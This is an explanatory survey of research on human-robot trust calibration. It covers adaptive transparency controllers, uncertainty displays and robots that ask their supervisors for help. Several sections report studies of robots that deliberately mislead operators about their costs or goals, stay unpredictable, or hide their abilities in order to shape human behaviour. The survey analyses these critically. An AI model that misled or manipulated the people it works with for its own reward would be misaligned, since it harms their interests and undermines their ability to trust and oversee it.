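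In the simulated missions, an operator searches 15 buildings as fast as possible and chooses light or heavy armor for each one. Half of the buildings contain gunmen. Searching in heavy armor always takes 7 seconds. Searching in light armor takes 3 seconds if the building is empty and 23 if it contains gunmen, because the operator needs 20 seconds to recover from an injury. A robot surveys each building first and recommends one kind of armor. It is right 70% of the time, whether or not the building contains gunmen.

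The robot can report at three levels of detail, which Akash and colleagues call levels of transparency. At the low level, it reports whether it detected gunmen and recommends which armor to wear. The medium level adds a bar showing how much danger its sensor registered. The high level also adds seven thermal images from inside the building, so operators can look for gunmen themselves.

### When an accurate operator should refuse the advice

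If the robot recommends light armor, there is a 70% chance that the building is empty. Following the advice takes $0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 23 = 9$ seconds on average, and heavy armor takes 7. For a robot with reliability $r$, light armor is the faster choice only if

$$3r + 23(1-r) < 7,$$

which requires $r$ to be above 80%. An operator who correctly believes that the robot is right 70% of the time should therefore refuse every recommendation of light armor, unless the sensor bar or the images reveal something more about that building.

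By contrast, the operator should follow advice to wear heavy armor unless they think the robot is right less than 20% of the time, because refusing it takes 17 seconds on average. So anyone whose trust is between 20% and 80% should wear heavy armor everywhere. Raising an operator's trust from 40% to an accurate 70% would correct their belief without changing what they should do.

An operator who always wears heavy armor spends 105 seconds searching per mission. One who always follows the robot's recommendation spends 120 seconds on average, and one who knew what was in each building would need 75. The bare recommendation is worthless to a well-informed operator, so any benefit from the robot has to come from the extra evidence.

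Akash and colleagues don't always distinguish trust from agreement. Their participants nearly always accepted advice to wear heavy armor, which they call over-trust because the robot was only 70% reliable. But given the penalties in this task, a person with perfectly accurate trust would accept that advice every time. The participants' mistake was accepting light-armor advice too often, and they couldn't do the arithmetic above because nobody told them how often the robot failed.

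### Trust and workload as hidden states

The controller plans with a POMDP with two hidden quantities, trust and workload, each either high or low. It includes workload because reading more information takes effort. The model assumes that trust affects only whether the operator agrees with the robot, and that workload affects only how long they take to decide. The controller can therefore estimate trust from agreement and workload from response time.

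Akash and colleagues fitted one model to data from 196 people, who each completed a mission at every level of transparency. In the model, operators start with high trust 87% of the time. Operators with high trust agree with the robot 98% of the time, while those with low trust disagree more than 99% of the time. Decisions take an average of 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload.

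With figures like these, "high trust" means almost the same as agreeing with the robot. This affects how we read the model's main finding about transparency, that the high level was in most cases the most likely to move people from high trust to low. In the first part of *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback*, Akash, Polson and colleagues (2019) had found a similar pattern in an earlier version of the task, where more transparency tended to raise low trust and lower high trust.

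This pattern could have a cause other than calibration. Suppose an operator believes the robot is right 70% of the time and usually follows it. The robot recommends light armor, but the operator sees a gunman in one of the images and puts on heavy armor. The operator may still believe the robot is right 70% of the time, but the model records a fall from high trust to low because disagreement is its only evidence about trust.

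### What the reward formula leaves out

The controller needs to know how much search time each level of trust will cost. Write $m$ for the robot's recommendation, $c$ for the operator's response (agree or disagree), $x$ for what is in the building, and $T$ for the resulting search time. The formula is then

$$\text{expected search time} = \sum_{c}\sum_{x} P(c \mid \theta)\,P(x \mid m)\,T(c, m, x).$$

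The first probability comes from the trust-behavior model and the second from the robot's reliability. Putting in the fitted values gives these averages, in seconds:

| | Robot recommends light armor | Robot recommends heavy armor |
|---|---|---|
| Operator has high trust | 8.96 | 7.21 |
| Operator has low trust | 7.01 | 16.97 |

The controller thus gains about 2 seconds from low trust when the robot recommends light armor, and nearly 10 from high trust when it recommends heavy armor. The calculation does not include how accurate the trust is.

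The formula also multiplies the two probabilities as if they were independent. Whether the operator agrees depends on trust, which changes with the kind of recommendation, the robot's last result and the level of transparency, but not with whether the current recommendation is right. The model can represent images that make people disagree more often, but it can't represent resolution, in the sense used earlier, because it can't include images that make people disagree specifically when the recommendation is wrong.

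An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose the images let an operator judge 90% of buildings correctly, whatever the robot recommends. This operator agrees with the robot 66% of the time and averages 6 seconds per building, which is better than either following the robot or always wearing heavy armor. From the 66% agreement rate alone, the formula predicts 9.4 seconds, which is worse than both, because it assumes the operator is equally likely to reject good and bad advice.

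Even the best outcome in the table, with low trust for every light-armor recommendation and high trust for every heavy-armor one, averages 7.1 seconds. That is slightly slower than ignoring the robot and wearing heavy armor everywhere. So under the controller's model, varying transparency could not make the robot useful to an operator who already knew the best fixed choice.

One remedy would be to model separately how well operators distinguish good advice from bad and how inclined they are to agree. Signal detection theory, the source of the $d'$ measure in the pothole experiment, makes this separation. Herse, Vitale and Williams combined the theory with a trust POMDP for a collaborative recommender system in *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*, though their evidence comes from simulation.

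### Three policies and three fixed displays

The full reward combines search time with the time the operator takes to decide:

$$R = -\big(\zeta \times \text{search time} + (1-\zeta) \times \text{response time}\big).$$

The designer chooses the weight $\zeta$. Akash and colleagues tested three values:

| $\zeta$ | One second of searching counts as much as | When the controller shows the images |
|---|---|---|
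| 0.50 | 1 second of deciding | Never |
| 0.91 | 10 seconds of deciding | When trust is very probably high |
| 0.95 | 19 seconds of deciding | When trust is probably high, and more often than at 0.91 |

The controller chooses a level of transparency using an approximation that assumes trust and workload will be known after the next step. This makes planning much faster, but it leaves the controller no reason to test the operator's trust in the way that the table-clearing arm did with the can.

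At a weight of 0.50, the controller switches between the low and medium levels. When the robot recommends light armor, the controller adds the sensor bar if trust and workload are both probably high, to discourage the operator from agreeing too readily. When the robot recommends heavy armor, the controller aims to keep trust high. If trust is already high, workload is low and the last recommendation was right, it shows the recommendation alone, because in the model this best preserves agreement.

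All the information is true, so this isn't deception, but the controller selects it for its effect on agreement. Withholding the images after a heavy-armor recommendation can also simply save time. Even an operator who read them perfectly would save only 1.2 seconds of searching on average, while moving from low to high workload adds 2.3 seconds of deciding.

When the robot recommends light armor, the same arithmetic favors showing the images. Reading them perfectly would save 4.8 seconds compared with following the robot, or 2.8 compared with always wearing heavy armor, and both savings exceed the 2.3 extra seconds spent deciding. A designer could therefore show the images after every light-armor recommendation and never after a heavy-armor one, without estimating trust. A weight of 0.50 counts every second equally, which matches the instruction to finish as fast as possible, but the controller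 with that weight never shows the images. This is probably partly because its formula does not include the benefit of exposing particular errors.

Akash and colleagues tested the policies in two more experiments, in which each person completed three missions in random order. In the first, 100 people worked with the 0.50 and 0.95 policies and with fixed high transparency. In the second, 97 people worked with the 0.91 policy, fixed medium transparency and fixed high transparency. The comparison also included the missions that the original 196 people had completed at fixed transparency levels.

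The display policy had a highly significant effect on both search time and response time. Among the fixed displays, search time fell as transparency increased, but operators took longer to decide when they had the images. The three adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures, and came closer to fixed high as $\zeta$ increased. The 0.91 policy led to shorter search times but longer response times than fixed medium transparency.

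These results show that a designer can trade decision speed against decision quality by changing one number, but not that the aid has to estimate trust to do so. A display that switched at random between low and high transparency would probably also produce speed and quality between those of the two fixed levels, and the designer could adjust the balance by choosing how often each appeared. Akash and colleagues didn't test such a display. Their only data on fixed low transparency came from the first group of participants, so comparisons with it are between different people.

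Fixed high transparency may have done better because the images helped people catch the robot's errors, an effect the reward formula cannot represent. But the images could also have reduced search time by making people more cautious, since wearing heavy armor everywhere leads to a shorter search time than following the robot. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their model may also miss effects of trust and workload on each other, and that they fitted it to missions in which transparency never changed, although the controller sometimes changed it rapidly.

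### Raising trust or avoiding injuries

An earlier experiment compared a controller designed to raise trust with one designed mainly to improve performance. In the second part of *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback* (Akash, Reid and Jain, 2019), 81 people searched 14 buildings per mission. Protective gear made a search take 15 seconds instead of 5, but an unprotected operator who met danger lost another two minutes. The robot was right 80% of the time, so following its advice to go without gear took an average of $5 + 0.2 \times 120 = 29$ seconds, compared with 15 seconds in gear. The advice would have been worth following only if the robot had been right at least 92% of the time.

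The first controller lost one point whenever trust was low and one whenever workload was high. The second had the same penalties, but also lost 25 points if the operator wore gear unnecessarily and 250 if they entered a dangerous building without it. The first controller's objective is close to maximizing trust, with an added penalty for high workload.

People had significantly fewer injuries with the performance controller than with the one meant to raise trust, but they took longer to decide because they saw detailed displays more often. Neither controller significantly changed how often people agreed with the robot, so the trust controller did not measurably raise trust. Both controllers shortened the missions compared with a baseline with random transparency levels, but practice may explain some of that improvement because the baseline mission always came first. The other two missions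 came in random order, so the difference in injuries between them is better evidence.

The number of correct decisions hardly changed even though injuries fell, so people must have worn gear in safe buildings more often. That trade is worthwhile when an injury loses 110 seconds more than wearing the gear would have, and unnecessary gear takes only 10. But it suggests that the performance controller mostly made people more cautious and did little to help them tell the robot's good advice from its bad advice.

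### Showing the reasoning or showing the confidence

Experiments with another decision aid separate these two effects. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed how the aid had reached its recommendation, including which conditions it had taken into account, such as weather, and how they affected each vehicle.

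This extra detail made people more accurate at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. They also decided faster and reported a lower workload, whereas the thermal images had slowed people down. Extra information need not add work if it replaces calculations the operator would otherwise have to do.

About half of the students also saw a confidence rating of "somewhat" or "highly" confident with each recommendation. Seeing the rating had no overall effect on accuracy. When it was "somewhat", students rejected more of the aid's advice, both right and wrong. The lower rating gave them a reason to doubt the recommendation but didn't help them find out what was wrong with it.

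In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, displaying the AI's confidence changed which recommendations people accepted but didn't improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a related explanation, that people struggled with the same cases as the AI. The thermal images have more potential to help because an operator may see something in them that the robot missed.

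Showing an aid's reasoning doesn't always make people more accurate. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), people used a similar aid that was right 80% of the time, and seeing its reasoning made them faster but no more accurate. More transparency did improve accuracy when the researchers pooled this work with their earlier studies of the same task.

The same experiments also tested letting operators choose how much to see, instead of leaving that to a controller. Operators chose the detailed display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Their decisions were no more accurate than with either fixed display. To choose well, people have to notice when they are likely to be wrong, which is hard when they have missed something.

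Telling people to look more carefully may not help much either. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback that told operators to slow down and check the display when their trust was inappropriate. The feedback didn't improve their accuracy, but showing more of the aid's reasoning did.

The best evidence for adjusting detail to trust comes from *Adjust for Trust*, whose assistant explained its answers only when people reported low trust. In those cases, the explanations reduced wrongful rejections of the assistant's answers by 13% to 31% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%, compared with no explanations. Explaining every answer worked less well and made doctors' diagnoses less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason, who ran the study, suspect that people who always got explanations saw too many misleading ones and stopped believing them.

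People also had to wait 15 seconds before answering whenever they saw an explanation, so the pause may account for some of the gain.

### How finely to show uncertainty

A robot that displays uncertainty can give one figure for a whole recommendation or a separate figure for each step behind it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested such options on 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

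| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | 65% |

Highlighting uncertain words made people significantly more likely to agree with the model, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step did not change agreement, but it made people check less. They clicked on the model's links for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the structured display let people assess the answer without looking elsewhere.

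None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. One likely reason is that the uncertainty figures were unreliable, since language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. The questions were also hard enough that checking didn't always help, and one participant who reported verifying answers carefully got only half of them right. The displays differed in format as well as level of detail, with a bar for the whole answer, a diagram for the reasoning steps and colored backgrounds for the words. The diagram itself may have discouraged checking.

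Explanations in words can have the same weakness. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions give a reader something to check the answer against, much as a thermal image lets an operator compare the robot's recommendation with what is in the building.

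## Robots whose goals differ from the operator's

The robots described so far share a score with their operator. Even the search robot reversed its advice to raise that shared score. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, instead give the robot and the operator separate rewards. The robot knows both rewards, while the operator knows only their own and has to infer the robot's goal from its actions.

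In the main example, a robot and an operator set a table in two rounds. Only one of them can bring plates in each round, and no more than two. At the end, each earns one point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. The carrier loses $k u^2$ points for the effort of bringing $u$ plates in a round, where $k$ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the operator.

The robot therefore loses 0.2 points for bringing one plate and 0.8 for bringing two. It should bring the second plate, because doing so adds a point and increases the penalty by only 0.6. In general, the second plate adds $3k$ to the penalty, so a carrier whose $k$ is below 1/3 should bring two plates, and one whose $k$ is between 1/3 and 1 should bring one. If the operator leaves all the work to the robot, the robot brings four plates and earns 2.4 points, while the operator earns 4.

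### Four models of the operator

The robot's best plan depends on what its designer assumes about the operator. Losey and Sadigh compare four assumptions:

| The robot treats the operator as | Robot brings | Operator brings | Robot's reward | Operator's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 2.4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Teachable at will | Nothing | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
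| Rational | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 2.4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 4.8 |

An informed operator already knows the robot's effort cost, so the robot has nothing to gain by hiding it. An operator who is teachable at will believes whatever suits the robot, for instance that carrying even one plate is too much for it. The row for this operator shows only the best case for the robot, since the model leaves out how the operator would come to believe this. The last two rows cover operators who start out confident that the robot's cost is low and learn from what they see.

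A trusting operator assumes that the robot acts as it would if the operator already knew its cost. Such a robot would bring a single plate only if its $k$ were between 1/3 and 1. When the robot brings one plate, the operator concludes that two would be too much for it and carries two in the next round. The operator's average estimate of $k$ is now 0.43, more than twice the true value.

A rational operator considers that the robot might be trying to influence them. The robot earns $3-k$ if holding back works and $4-8k$ if it does all the work, so any robot whose $k$ is above 1/7 has an incentive to hold back. Bringing a single plate is therefore weak evidence of a high cost. An operator who started out confident that the cost was low still expects the robot to bring two plates if they wait, so the robot gains nothing by pretending that its cost is high. But if the operator starts out thinking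 that $k$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.5, the robot can get even a rational operator to carry two plates.

Trust in this example is an assumption about the robot's motives, not an estimate of its chance of success. The operator loses two points by trusting the robot, one because there is one fewer plate on the table and one for the effort of carrying. The robot gains only 0.4. The sum of the two rewards falls from 6.4 to 4.8, so a robot that maximized the sum would bring all the plates itself instead of misleading the operator.

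### When both of them gain

Losey and Sadigh also simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a target for ten seconds. Both lost points for the table's final distance from the target and for their own effort. The robot's effort penalty averaged 5 and the person's 1, but the person initially believed the robot's was about 0.1, and so had reason to expect the robot to do most of the work.

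The robot began by pushing the table away from the target. The person concluded that it had little interest in getting there and took over. This robot used more effort in total than robots that always pushed forwards, but the table ended up closer to the target, and both the robot and the person did better by their own objectives.

Losey and Sadigh describe this as misleading the person, but the person's initial estimate was about a fiftieth of the true cost, so at least the first part of the change made it more accurate. Some of the benefit may have come from correcting a mistake that was hurting both of them. If so, a robot that stated its effort cost might have done as well without pushing the table backwards, but none of the simulated robots could state theirs.

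The signal also fails if the person doesn't learn from it. With simulated people who never changed their estimate, the robot could do worse than robots that always pushed forwards, because it had wasted effort on the signal. Losey and Sadigh advise designers who are unsure whether people will learn to assume that they learn quickly, which makes the robot push backwards less.

They then tested the idea on ten people, who used a keyboard to move a cart and balance a simulated pendulum on it. A robot also pushed the cart. In five trials, it always pushed to keep the pendulum upright. In another five, its reward counted participation as well as balance, so it first unbalanced the pendulum to get the participant to take over.

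When the robot unbalanced the pendulum, people were active significantly more of the time, but the pendulum was upright significantly less. Agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Although people saw the two robots' goals differently, they felt they understood both robots about equally well, with scores of 5.45 and 5.05.

Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot misled the participants, but the 3.45 needs careful interpretation because it also reflects answers to the statement that the robot's objective differed from the participant's. That statement was partly true, since only the robot's reward counted participation. The extra effort may not have been caused by a false belief either, because a pendulum that starts to fall needs more correction whatever the person thinks the robot wants.

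The case for this kind of influence is strongest in rehabilitation. Robots that assist stroke patients can help too much, so that patients stop exerting themselves. Losey and Sadigh suggest that a robot could avoid this by acting in ways that encourage the patient to participate. The patient might prefer an easier session today but also wants to recover, so the robot's reward for participation may serve the patient's own long-term goal. That is also a reason to try telling patients what the robot is doing. A physiotherapist can say that she will help less from now on, and a robot could display the same message. The pendulum study didn't test a robot that disclosed its purpose, so it can't show that people participate more when the robot hides it.

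### Whose reward is the team reward?

The formula for team reward in the first section had a single score $r$. When the robot's reward $R_r$ and the operator's reward $R_h$ differ, the designer has to decide how much each should count:

$$w R_r + (1-w) R_h.$$

At $w=1$ the robot pursues only its own reward, and at $w=0.5$ it maximizes the sum of its reward and the operator's. In the plate example, the robot gains 0.4 points by misleading a trusting operator, and the operator loses 2. Misleading the operator therefore raises the weighted total only when $w$ is above 5/6, which means the designer counts the robot's reward more than five times as heavily as the operator's.

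Adding the two rewards is not automatically fair either, because the designer chose the size of the robot's effort penalty. The penalty might stand for energy, wear, or time that the robot could spend elsewhere, which are really losses to its owner. If the designer raised $k$ for the robot from 0.2 to 0.3, the sum would be highest when the operator carried all four plates.

Some research on self-driving cars gives the robot a reward that opposes the person's. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, call a robot influential if it increases its own reward by changing a person's behavior. The definition does not depend on the person's reward. In their driving experiments, the simulated car lost points when the human driver went faster, while the driver earned points for making progress. Their running example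 is a car that tries to keep an aggressive driver at a safe speed, which could benefit others on the road.

The car's influence didn't last. Over 36 encounters, ten people at a driving simulator learned to get past it and made more progress by the end, and 45 online participants became less likely to give way. The car treated each encounter as new and didn't account for people changing how they responded to it.

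Sagheb and colleagues' solution for a drone was to keep people guessing. They added a term to its reward:

$$\lambda H(\phi_{t+1}) + \text{the robot's own reward},$$

where $\phi_{t+1}$ is the person's belief about what the robot is trying to maximize, $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain that belief is, and $\lambda$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The drone repeatedly crossed the path of someone walking across a room. With the extra term, it switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Over 25 encounters with each of 11 people, it spent significantly less time backing up than a drone without the term.

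In another driving study with 20 people, a car that planned for how drivers adapt kept them slower than two other cars did, over 30 encounters in each of two road settings. One of the other cars had random noise in its movements, so being unpredictable wasn't enough to produce the same effect. Participants found the car that planned for adaptation harder to predict. Calibration would give people an accurate idea of the robot's goal, whereas the drone's extra term rewards it for keeping that idea vague.

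Mun and colleagues also tested a car that merged transparently until drivers stopped giving way, and only then became unpredictable. Drivers gave way to it about as much as to the car that was always unpredictable, and their median trust rating was 3 out of 7, compared with 2 for the other. They trusted the always transparent car more, but increasingly exploited it.

A robot can have a reason to conceal something even when it has the same reward as the operator. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) had people and a robot arm build a tower of blocks for a shared score. The person didn't know whether the arm could reach the large blocks or only small ones nearby. A capable arm could show that it can reach the large blocks, but this takes time, and the person may not realize it soon enough to make use of it. In a short task, the team can score more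 if the capable arm goes for the small blocks, as a limited arm would. Across two studies with 43 people, participants earned more in short tasks with robots that hid their abilities, and liked them about as much as transparent ones.

### Learning the operator's priorities

The robot and the person can also disagree about how to do a task that both want done. Bhat and Shi used search missions to record how often people agreed with a robot. The aim was to finish quickly without the soldier getting hurt, but nobody told the participants how to weigh speed against safety.

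At each of 40 sites, the robot recommended either sending in an armored vehicle or going without it. Deploying the vehicle took about 15 seconds, and meeting a threat without it cost the soldier 5 points of health. The robot scored each outcome as

$$R = -w \times \text{health lost} - (1-w) \times \text{time lost},$$

and the participant might have a different $w$ in mind.

Values from a related simulation in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) illustrate the effect of such a difference. Meeting a threat unprotected takes away 10 units of health, and using the vehicle takes 10 units of time. Suppose the robot and the operator agree that the chance of a threat is 60%. A robot with $w=0.5$ expects to lose 3 points without the vehicle and 5 with it, so it recommends going without. An operator with $w=0.7$ expects to lose 4.2 points without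 the vehicle and 3 with it, so they want to use it.

The robot can learn the operator's $w$ from whether they take its advice, and it learns more when they reject it. It predicts their choices with the disuse model, in which people who don't follow the advice usually choose what is best by their own priorities. Suppose that in the example above the robot initially considers $w = 0.3$ and $w = 0.7$ equally likely. If the operator rejects the advice, the probability that $w$ is 0.7 rises to 99%. If they accept it, that probability falls to 36% when trust is 0.42, but only to 48% when trust is 0.9, because a trusting operator might have followed the advice whatever their priorities.

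Bhat and Shi compared three versions of the robot. One kept fixed priorities and assumed that the participant shared them. Another learned the participant's priorities and used them to predict their trust and choices, but kept pursuing its own. The third learned the participant's priorities and adopted them. In one experiment, the learning robots started with no idea of what people wanted, and 24 people completed a mission with each version:

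| | Fixed priorities | Learned but not adopted | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Agreement with the robot (out of 40) | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| Intention to rely on it (out of 7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Workload | 38 | 40 | 31 |
| Performance | 46 | 49 | 52 |

The differences between the first and last columns are statistically significant on every measure except performance. The robot in the middle column also estimated the participant's priorities but did not change its advice to match. It earned hardly more trust than the robot that never learned those priorities, because people responded to advice that suited them.

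The performance score combined the health and time remaining, using the weights participants had stated before the mission. It was therefore close to the operator's own reward, but it did not clearly rise when the robot adopted the operator's priorities. Bhat and colleagues suggest that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they made similar choices with all three robots. Agreement rose because the robot adapted to the participants' choices. A designer seeking only to maximize this score would have had little reason to make the robot adapt, although adapting made the work less frustrating.

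In the other experiment, with 30 people, the robots started from an estimate of typical priorities based on earlier participants. Average trust was 0.73, 0.71 and 0.72 for the three versions, and adapting brought no benefit. A good guess about what most people wanted was enough, at least for students at one university. Participants were less willing to rely on the adapting robot than on the fixed one (3.7 against 4.3 out of 7), possibly because its changing advice made it less predictable.

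Adopting the operator's priorities also assumes that they are right for the task. Bhat and colleagues question this, and suggest that a robot should sometimes compromise between its own priorities and the operator's. An operator who sends the vehicle to every site may be acting sensibly given their priorities, but still finish too late for the people who depend on the search.

### When low trust is not about reliability

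Differences in priorities are a problem for the calibration objective because they change what counts as a success. Bhat and colleagues' simulated operator considers a recommendation successful if the outcome was at least as good, by the operator's own priorities, as the alternative would have been. A robot with $w=0.5$ always has reason to recommend going without the vehicle, since by its priorities even a certain threat would be no worse than the delay. This advice never fails for an operator in a hurry ($w=0.3$), but for a cautious one ($w=0.7$) it fails whenever the site contains a threat. If 70% of the sites contain threats, the robot is 100% reliable for the hurried operator and 30% reliable for the cautious one.

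A cautious operator whose trust is 0.3 is therefore perfectly calibrated by their own standard but badly under-trusts the robot by the robot's standard. Showing them how accurate the scanner is wouldn't raise their trust, because they never doubted the scanner. Telling them that the robot gives time and health equal weight would help more. They could then follow its advice where the chance of a threat is below 43%, which is where their own priorities also favor going without the vehicle, and ignore it elsewhere. Their overall trust might not rise, but its resolution would improve.

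In the simulations, differences between the robot's and the operator's priorities damaged trust mainly when threats were common. When threats were rare, going without the vehicle usually turned out well, and even cautious operators kept trusting a robot that gave less weight to their health than they did. A safe trial period could therefore build trust in a robot whose priorities would cause problems only in more dangerous conditions.

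Shared priorities don't guarantee trust either. Suppose the robot and the operator both have $w=0.95$ and the chance of a threat is 30%. Using the vehicle loses 0.5 points and going without it loses 2.85 on average, so the robot rightly recommends the vehicle. But 70% of the time there is no threat, and the operator counts the advice as a failure because it wasted time. Bhat and colleagues found low trust in this situation. An explanation could help here, because the operator is judging good advice by its results rather than by what anyone could have known beforehand.

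The drone study by Xie and colleagues suggests that people distinguish a robot's goals from its ability. After a searching task, participants decided whether to delegate two other tasks to the drone: a mapping task, which needed the same skill but involved a different choice of goals, and a firefighting task, which needed a different skill but a similar attitude to risk. Their views of the drone's ability and of its intentions seemed to carry over separately to the new tasks. Xie and colleagues conclude that calibrating overall trust is not enough, and that a robot meant to teach people when to delegate should give them an accurate idea of both its ability and its intentions. For example, a passenger may rightly trust a car's steering while suspecting, also rightly, that it would take risks to arrive sooner.

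Some questionnaires make a similar distinction. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023) describes a scale that began with two broad dimensions, trust in an agent's capacity and moral trust. Respondents can mark any item as not fitting the robot, and they do this more often for simple robots, especially with the moral items. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) proposes an experiment to test whether a moral violation damages trust more than a performance failure that does equal harm.

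A robot that watches only the operator's choices can't tell whether they rejected its advice because they doubt the scanner or because they care more about health. Bhat and Shi's learning rule treats every rejection as evidence about priorities. If an operator wrongly believed that the scanner misses threats, the robot would conclude that they are very cautious. It would then recommend the vehicle too often, even by the operator's own priorities, and the operator's trust might rise even though the advice had got worse.

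Asking people what they think the robot's goals are would help, but their answers are easy to influence. The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes a study in which people rated a robot as more benevolent and honest when they learned that its stated intention was to sacrifice itself for others. A designer can add such a statement without changing the robot's reward. The review also cites the argument that automation has no intentions, so beliefs about its benevolence are beliefs about its designer. On that view, an operator who doubts a robot's goals needs to know what reward its designer gave it.

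## A robot that asks its supervisor for help

A robot built for team reward can also influence its operator by asking for help with a difficult task. In *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava designed a policy for when a robot should ask, partly to avoid losing the operator's trust. Their group at Michigan State University later estimated a model from human data and tested the resulting policy. The numbers below come from that longer study.

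The robot is an arm on a moving base that collects objects from shelves. For each object, it either tries to collect it or asks the operator to take over with a joystick. The operator watches throughout and can interrupt an attempt without being asked. The robot succeeds in 97% of its attempts when the surroundings are simple (an easy object) and in 75% when they are complex (a hard object).

The robot plans with a POMDP whose state consists of the operator's trust (hidden, and either high or low), the difficulty of the current object, and the outcome of the last task. The robot can attempt to collect the object or ask the operator for help, and it observes whether the operator lets it work or takes over. It earns no reward for trust itself. The average rewards in the study fit a scale of 3 points for an object the robot collects by itself, −4 for a failed attempt, 0 for an interruption,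 and 1 for an object the operator collects on request.

On this scale, an uninterrupted attempt at a hard object is worth $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 4 = 1.25$ points on average, slightly more than a request. The team therefore does best when the robot tries hard objects and the operator lets it. An operator has reason to interrupt only if they think the robot's chance of success is below 57%.

### What the first experiment showed

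To estimate the model, the researchers had 39 students supervise the robot for 71 objects each, 41 easy and 30 hard. The robot asked for help at random, for 10% of the easy objects and 33% of the hard ones. After discarding the data of six people who didn't pay attention or follow instructions, the researchers used the Baum-Welch algorithm, which alternates between inferring the hidden trust from people's behavior and adjusting the model's probabilities to fit.

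In the fitted model, operators start with high trust 82% of the time, perhaps partly because they had read that the robot could usually recognize complex surroundings and adjust to them. They almost never interrupt attempts at easy objects, whatever their level of trust. With hard objects, they interrupt 6% of attempts when trust is high and 57% when it is low.

| Event | Effect on trust, easy object | Effect on trust, hard object |
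|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | Low trust stays low | Low trust becomes high 64% of the time |
| Robot fails | High trust becomes low 71% of the time | High trust becomes low 33% of the time |
| Robot asks for help | No change | Low trust becomes high 13% of the time |

Failing at an easy task lowers trust more than failing at a hard one, as we'd expect if people treat outcomes as evidence of ability. Successes with easy objects don't restore trust, so this robot couldn't gain an operator's trust by starting with safe objects, the way the table-clearing arm did.

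The researchers suggest that a request raises trust because it makes the robot look cautious to someone who already expects it to fail. But the evidence for this effect is weak. The estimate of 13% has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no effect.

The researchers also checked whether their hidden state represented trust by comparing it with people's trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimated probability of high trust generally rose with the rating. But nobody gave a rating below 3, so there is little evidence about strong distrust.

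### When the robot asks

Under the policy that maximizes reward, the robot never asks for help with an easy object. It asks for help with a hard object unless it estimates the probability of high trust to be above about 0.73.

If $b$ is that probability, the expected reward for attempting a hard object is

$$1.25 \times \big(0.94\,b + 0.43\,(1-b)\big),$$

where 0.94 and 0.43 are the chances that an operator with high or low trust doesn't interrupt. This equals 1, the apparent value of a request, when $b$ is 0.73. A robot that cared only about the current object would therefore use practically the same threshold. The researchers describe the requests as a way of building trust, but the immediate benefit of avoiding an interruption is enough to explain them. In the fitted model, an attempt is even the better way to restore low trust. The operator allows it 43% of the time, it then succeeds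 75% of the time, and trust recovers after 64% of those successes, which makes 21% in all, compared with 13% for a request.

The robot starts with $b = 0.82$, so it tries the first hard object itself. If the operator interrupts, $b$ drops to 0.32. Each later request for help raises $b$ a little because of the 13% effect, and the robot tries again after about seven requests. If the operator instead lets the first attempt go ahead and it fails, $b$ drops only to 0.62, and the robot tries again after about three requests.

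The operator always helps when asked, so a request gives the robot no new evidence about trust. The robot's growing confidence comes almost entirely from the uncertain 13% estimate. If requests had no effect on trust, the robot would keep asking for help because its model wrongly predicted that trust would recover, and it would then start attempting hard objects again too soon.

### Testing the policy

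In the second experiment, 20 new people worked with this policy and with one that ignored trust, in random order. Each policy handled 20 easy and 20 hard objects. The policy that ignored trust used the average interruption rate for hard objects, 18%, which made an attempt worth 1.02 points, so it never asked for help. With two participants excluded, the median score was 84 points with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the other, a significant difference (p = 0.0007).

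The trust-aware robot also collected more objects by itself, even though it left some to its supervisor by asking for help. The interruptions and failures it avoided must therefore have outnumbered its requests.

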